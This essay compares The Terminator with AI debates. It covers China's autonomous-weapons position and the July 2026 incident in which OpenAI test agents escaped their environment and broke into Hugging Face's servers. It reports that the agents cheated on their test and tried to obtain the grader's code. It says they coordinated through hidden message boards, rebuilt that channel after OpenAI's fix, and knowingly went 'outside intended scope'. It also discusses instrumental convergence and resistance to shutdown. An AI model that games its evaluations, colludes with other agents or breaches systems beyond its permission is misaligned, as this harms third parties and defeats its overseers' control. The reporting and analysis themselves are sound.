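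None of this directly contradicts Jiang's statement, because he objected to unlimited use and American dominance, not to armies having AI. China's position is weakest on its promise of human control. At the CCW talks, China has described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want to buy. It might not even cover the Terminator of the 1984 film, which hunts a woman by name and so is not obviously indiscriminate.

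On nuclear weapons, Beijing has at least accepted the principle of human control, in Xi Jinping's 2024 statement with Joe Biden.

*Do we want a world in which algorithms hold the trigger?* (Li, 2026), published in *China Daily*, praised Anthropic for drawing a line and credited "a federal judge with a backbone." A Chinese company would find it much harder to defy its defense ministry and then beat it in court. Li also left out that Amodei wants AI to help "defeat our autocratic adversaries," and that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

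### The image in a rival's hands

Jiang used The Terminator to accuse the United States, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had distanced itself from the film and sought a rule for every army. The plot suited his accusation because Americans build Skynet and give it control of their missiles. Robert Work had imagined America's competitors, rather than America, going "to Terminators."

He also had an interest in the outcome that a campaigner lacks. Two Taiwanese defense researchers, Chai and Hsieh, judged in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (2024) that China would remain behind the United States in military AI in the short term. A country that is behind gains more from limits on the leader than the leader does. It also has more to fear from the leader's weapons, so self-interest does not show that the warning was insincere. But self-interest does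 make the warning easy for Americans to discount, even where Horowitz and other Americans say much the same thing.

Each government can also cite the other's conduct as a reason to move faster, and neither can inspect the other's software to check the accusations. In early March, a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking defended plans for AI tools to probe Chinese power grids as a response to China's "lack of guardrails." The remark was quoted to China's foreign ministry in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). Just over a week later, Jiang accused the United States of removing its guardrails.

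## "Skynet Day" and whether AI risk resembles the film, July 2026

Four months after Jiang Bin's statement, American reporters used the same films to describe a non-military incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On July 26, 2026, the Associated Press (AP) reported that "Skynet Day" was the new shorthand for July 22.

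The name revived an old disagreement among people who fear that AI could escape human control. Many of them have spent years asking journalists to leave *The Terminator* out of their coverage, but some think the film gets the main point right.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI was testing how well AI can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each one a program to attack alone. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible under the rules of the test. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another.

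Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies risks from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

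The evidence about motive comes from the notes these models write as they work through a problem. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. They looked for data at Hugging Face that would show how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader or get its code, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

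Early reports had treated the second motive as the main one. On July 22, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model broke in to "cheat on the test by stealing the answers."

The agents were wrong about the grader. As far as the investigators could tell, it never read the records, so the agents could have earned full marks without the attack by handing in the answers they already had.

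The 60 and 30 percent figures are rough. The investigators had one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the motives, and they had no time to check the results in detail. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on that model. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and its agreement with the investigators did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

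It is clearer that the agents recognized they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. None of the hesitation the investigators described stopped the attack as a whole.

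### A name for July 22

The AP story by Kellman and Bahr does not identify who coined "Skynet Day" and quotes nobody using it. Its headline, which includes the words "For some" and "so-called," is more cautiously worded than its text. Fortune (2026) ran the same story, and the OECD's online log of AI incidents also used the name in its entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). The AP may therefore have spread the phrase more than it reported existing use.

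The break-in happened before July 22. The main attack began on July 11 and had largely died down by July 13. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, when it was asking Hugging Face for help with another problem it was investigating.

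July 22 seems to mark the public reaction to OpenAI's account. Logan Graham, who runs a team at Anthropic that looks for dangers in AI models, posted that he had told his colleagues to remember "the first true AI safety incident." The OECD entry dates the break-in itself to July 22, though its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the organization's views.

Kellman and Bahr also compared the incident with the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use an elevator and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door. Those scenes fit better than anything in *The Terminator*, because in each a dangerous animal gets past a barrier after people underestimate it and, unlike Skynet, it has not been put in charge of anything. But a dinosaur does not suggest computers or nuclear war, and the reporters built their story around Skynet, though they told readers that the Skynet of the films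 "is not at hand."

### Why some AI researchers reject the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected to such comparisons in his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence." He complained that people kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he raised the subject. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good story, so a film is not evidence of how likely those events are. Yet people who remember a film vividly tend to start from its plot and adjust from there, even when they know it is invented.

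The objection that *The Terminator* is not evidence that a military network will rebel applies equally to comforting films. One example is *Iron Man*, which Robert Work used in 2016 to imply that a machine will remain a loyal assistant.

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, objected to what the films lead people to fear. Its list of myths about advanced AI includes the beliefs that the danger is AI turning evil or becoming conscious, and that robots are the main concern. The institute worries instead about a very capable system whose goals differ from people's. It points out that such a system needs only an internet connection, not a body, and the agents at Hugging Face had no bodies.

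Others thought the film made the subject look silly. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. In 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on every side were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. Stuart Russell made the same complaint about the pictures used for autonomous weapons.

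### Why others defend it

Both podcast remarks appear in a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. Skluug thinks the critics have misremembered the film. The post reduces the worry about AI to two claims, that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and Skynet fits both.

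The main argument is about motive. Many researchers expect that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being turned off and to remove obstacles, because it could not reach the goal otherwise. They call this instrumental convergence. It requires no ill will, and skluug finds none in Skynet, unlike the computer in *The Matrix* that gives a speech about its contempt for people. Reese says in the first film that Skynet "saw all people as a threat," and in the second Skynet fights back when its operators try to shut it down.

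The dialogue supports this reading. It also answers the part of the Future of Life Institute's list about AI turning evil, but not the part about consciousness, because in the second film the panic and the war follow from Skynet becoming self-aware.

The post concedes several differences:

- The time travel is absurd, though skluug doubts that anyone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* means that part.
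- Skynet never does anything especially clever, and people stand a fair chance against it. A real superintelligence might leave them none, so skluug would call the danger "worse than Terminator."
- Some researchers expect a more gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on many AI systems that later fail or turn against them.

Even the last difference is smaller than it first looks. The journalist Dylan Matthews had argued in Vox that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*, based on this gradual scenario from the researcher Paul Christiano. Matthews took Christiano to mean that AI would gain influence by persuading people. Christiano later explained that he also meant control of resources, and gave "controls the military" as a central example. A commenter under the post, apparently Matthews, thanked skluug and admitted that he had not seen the film in a while when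 he wrote the article.

The post also argues that if experts say the danger is nothing like the film and then describe machines that wipe out humanity, listeners will suspect them of hiding something. Films can also win support for precautions. The philosopher Toby Ord thought *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space heading for Earth, had helped win support for asteroid defense. But he gave some of the credit to a real comet that had hit Jupiter, and AI had no comparable event when skluug was writing.

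None of this answers Yudkowsky's 2007 objection, since even a realistic plot isn't evidence that anything like it will happen. But skluug uses the film to explain what researchers fear, not to prove them right, so the argument doesn't depend on answering that objection. Yudkowsky's other point, that people start from the plot and adjust too little, is a bigger problem. Someone who starts from *Terminator 2* will expect a single machine that becomes self-aware at a particular moment and immediately attacks people.

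### The film and the incident compared

The Hugging Face break-in had none of these. The table compares it with the 1991 version of Skynet.

| Feature | Skynet | OpenAI's agents | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | The government puts it in charge of strategic defense | OpenAI gave them a limited test; they took the access they used at Hugging Face | No |
| Self-awareness | Begins at 2:14 a.m. and leads to the war | Not a subject of the investigation, and not needed to explain the attack | No |
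| Motive | To survive | Mainly to learn how a test was graded | Only in part |
| Resistance to shutdown | Starts a nuclear war to prevent it | Most stopped at once, apparently without warning; some of the others waited | No sign of it, but hardly a test |
| Access to weapons | The US strategic arsenal | None | No |

The difference over authority matters most for policy. Keeping people in charge of the missiles would have prevented the war in the film, but such a rule would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody had given the agents permission to enter its servers. The third film is closer to the Hugging Face break-in, because Skynet spreads through the internet before the military gives it control. But a break-in at a startup does not show how hard it would be to enter a nuclear command network.

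The similar motives partly support skluug's reading. Skynet and the agents both did harm as a means to something else, not out of hatred. But Skynet's aim is to stay alive, while some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. They ended their work early, or risked crashing the program they needed for their task, so the others could learn how the test was run. One agent told another to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath."

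This does not show that the agents accepted being shut down. An agent that ended its run lost its own chance at a passing score, but about 95 percent of the agents ran on the same internal model, so hundreds of copies carried on. Agents near the end of their runs also passed their notes to others. They were protecting the shared project rather than themselves, but that could also make a system hard to stop.

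The agents had little opportunity to resist being shut down. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them without warning, so they had no chance to prevent it. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, one guessed that the service was down and decided to wait.

The failure of OpenAI's earlier fix is more worrying. In late June, agents had been exchanging messages in much the same way. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system the agents were using, and erased their messages. It restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the next day new agents had found another way to communicate. They didn't need to remember the first message board, because they had similar problems and the same kind of access.

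The strongest similarity, which the table leaves out, is that in both cases the people in charge had built something that did what they had neither asked for nor expected. Skynet's operators notice at once, while OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main attack to recognize the agents as its own.

The computer in *WarGames* is a closer match in one respect, because it also continues a game in the real world. But unlike that computer, the agents at Hugging Face could tell the test from a real company's servers, and most of them carried on.

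### What Cameron has warned about

The AP story begins, "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us." Cameron made the same claim in July 2023, when he told an interviewer, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen" (CTV News, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*). The AP reporters doubted that he had meant the first film as a warning, and repeated the story that the idea came to him in a fever dream. His claim fits the 1991 sequel better, since he said at the time that he wanted it to make people think about nuclear war.

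His recent warnings are mostly about weapons. In the 2023 interview he called "the weaponization of AI" the biggest danger and predicted an arms race, in which each side builds such weapons because it expects the other to. Computers might then fight a battle too fast for people to step in, leaving them with "no ability to deescalate." He also said that companies developing AI for profit are "teaching greed" and those developing it for defense are "teaching paranoia."

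In October 2024, James Cameron sent a video message to a summit on AI and robotics in Washington, hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in these technologies. Wolters (2024), in *James Cameron*, dates the message to October 23. According to the think tank (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2026), Cameron asked how soon after general AI existed someone would attach it to a weapon, and answered that it would be about ten minutes after an adversary did it first. In a video from the same year, probably the same one, he said that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing."

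In August 2025, while discussing a film he was planning about Hiroshima, Cameron said there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combined AI with weapons, including nuclear ones, according to The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse*. In the same interview, quoted by The A.V. Club, he said that decisions in war now come so fast that it might take a superintelligence to handle them, and "maybe we'll be smart and keep a human in the loop." But he added that people are fallible too and have come close to starting a nuclear war by mistake.

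This is a fair summary of the dispute over the American dead hand. Cameron has no special knowledge of nuclear command, but his arguments about speed and rivalry do not depend on his films, and specialists had said much of the same before him. He does not oppose AI in general, since he sits on the board of Stability AI, which makes image and video generators.

The break-in only weakly supports these warnings, because it involved neither weapons nor a rival power. It is more relevant to his point about speed. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of one agent's discovery, and people at Hugging Face cut off the last of them two days later.

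### Military AI after July

Kellman and Bahr tried to connect the break-in to war in a story that moves from Hugging Face to the Pentagon's growing use of AI, and then to two Israeli programs. Gospel suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says analysts and senior officers examine the suggestions independently. One Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under "a pleasant name (Lavender)."

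Both programs are decision-support tools, and Israel had been using Gospel since 2021, so the July events revealed nothing new about them. The story also quotes General Selva on the "Terminator conundrum," which it describes as machines making life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. His original question, about how to predict what a learning machine will do, fits the break-in much better, because OpenAI's agents did something during a test that the test was not designed to measure.

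On September 1, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the attack as a "warning shot" about keeping agents inside their test environments. One of the investigators used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adding that it "might be the last one we get." Coverage returned to films later in September, when NPR ran a program on killer AI in the movies. The introduction to Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, says such stories "feel more real than ever."

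California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit did not concern military AI, although OpenAI is one of the companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

It is less clear whether officials began to talk about military AI differently, but their plans show little sign of a change. In September they were still promoting AI for Golden Dome and announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command. A break-in by a company's test agents is easy to treat as a problem for cybersecurity staff, and Pentagon officials may have done so.

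By late October, at least one writer on AI in war had set the film aside. In *Forget the Terminator*, published in the British newspaper The New World, Muir (2026) argued that the dangerous changes are gradual and already under way. He cited software that recommends targets, which he says was part of the process that led to an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed 120 children.

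Muir also described a Russian drone that crashed on July 6 while attacking a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three people. He called this the first documented case of a fully AI-guided Russian drone killing civilians. It happened five days before the main attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, the drone's attack is closer to what the machines in the films do than anything OpenAI's agents did. However, people had sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to decide only what to hit there.
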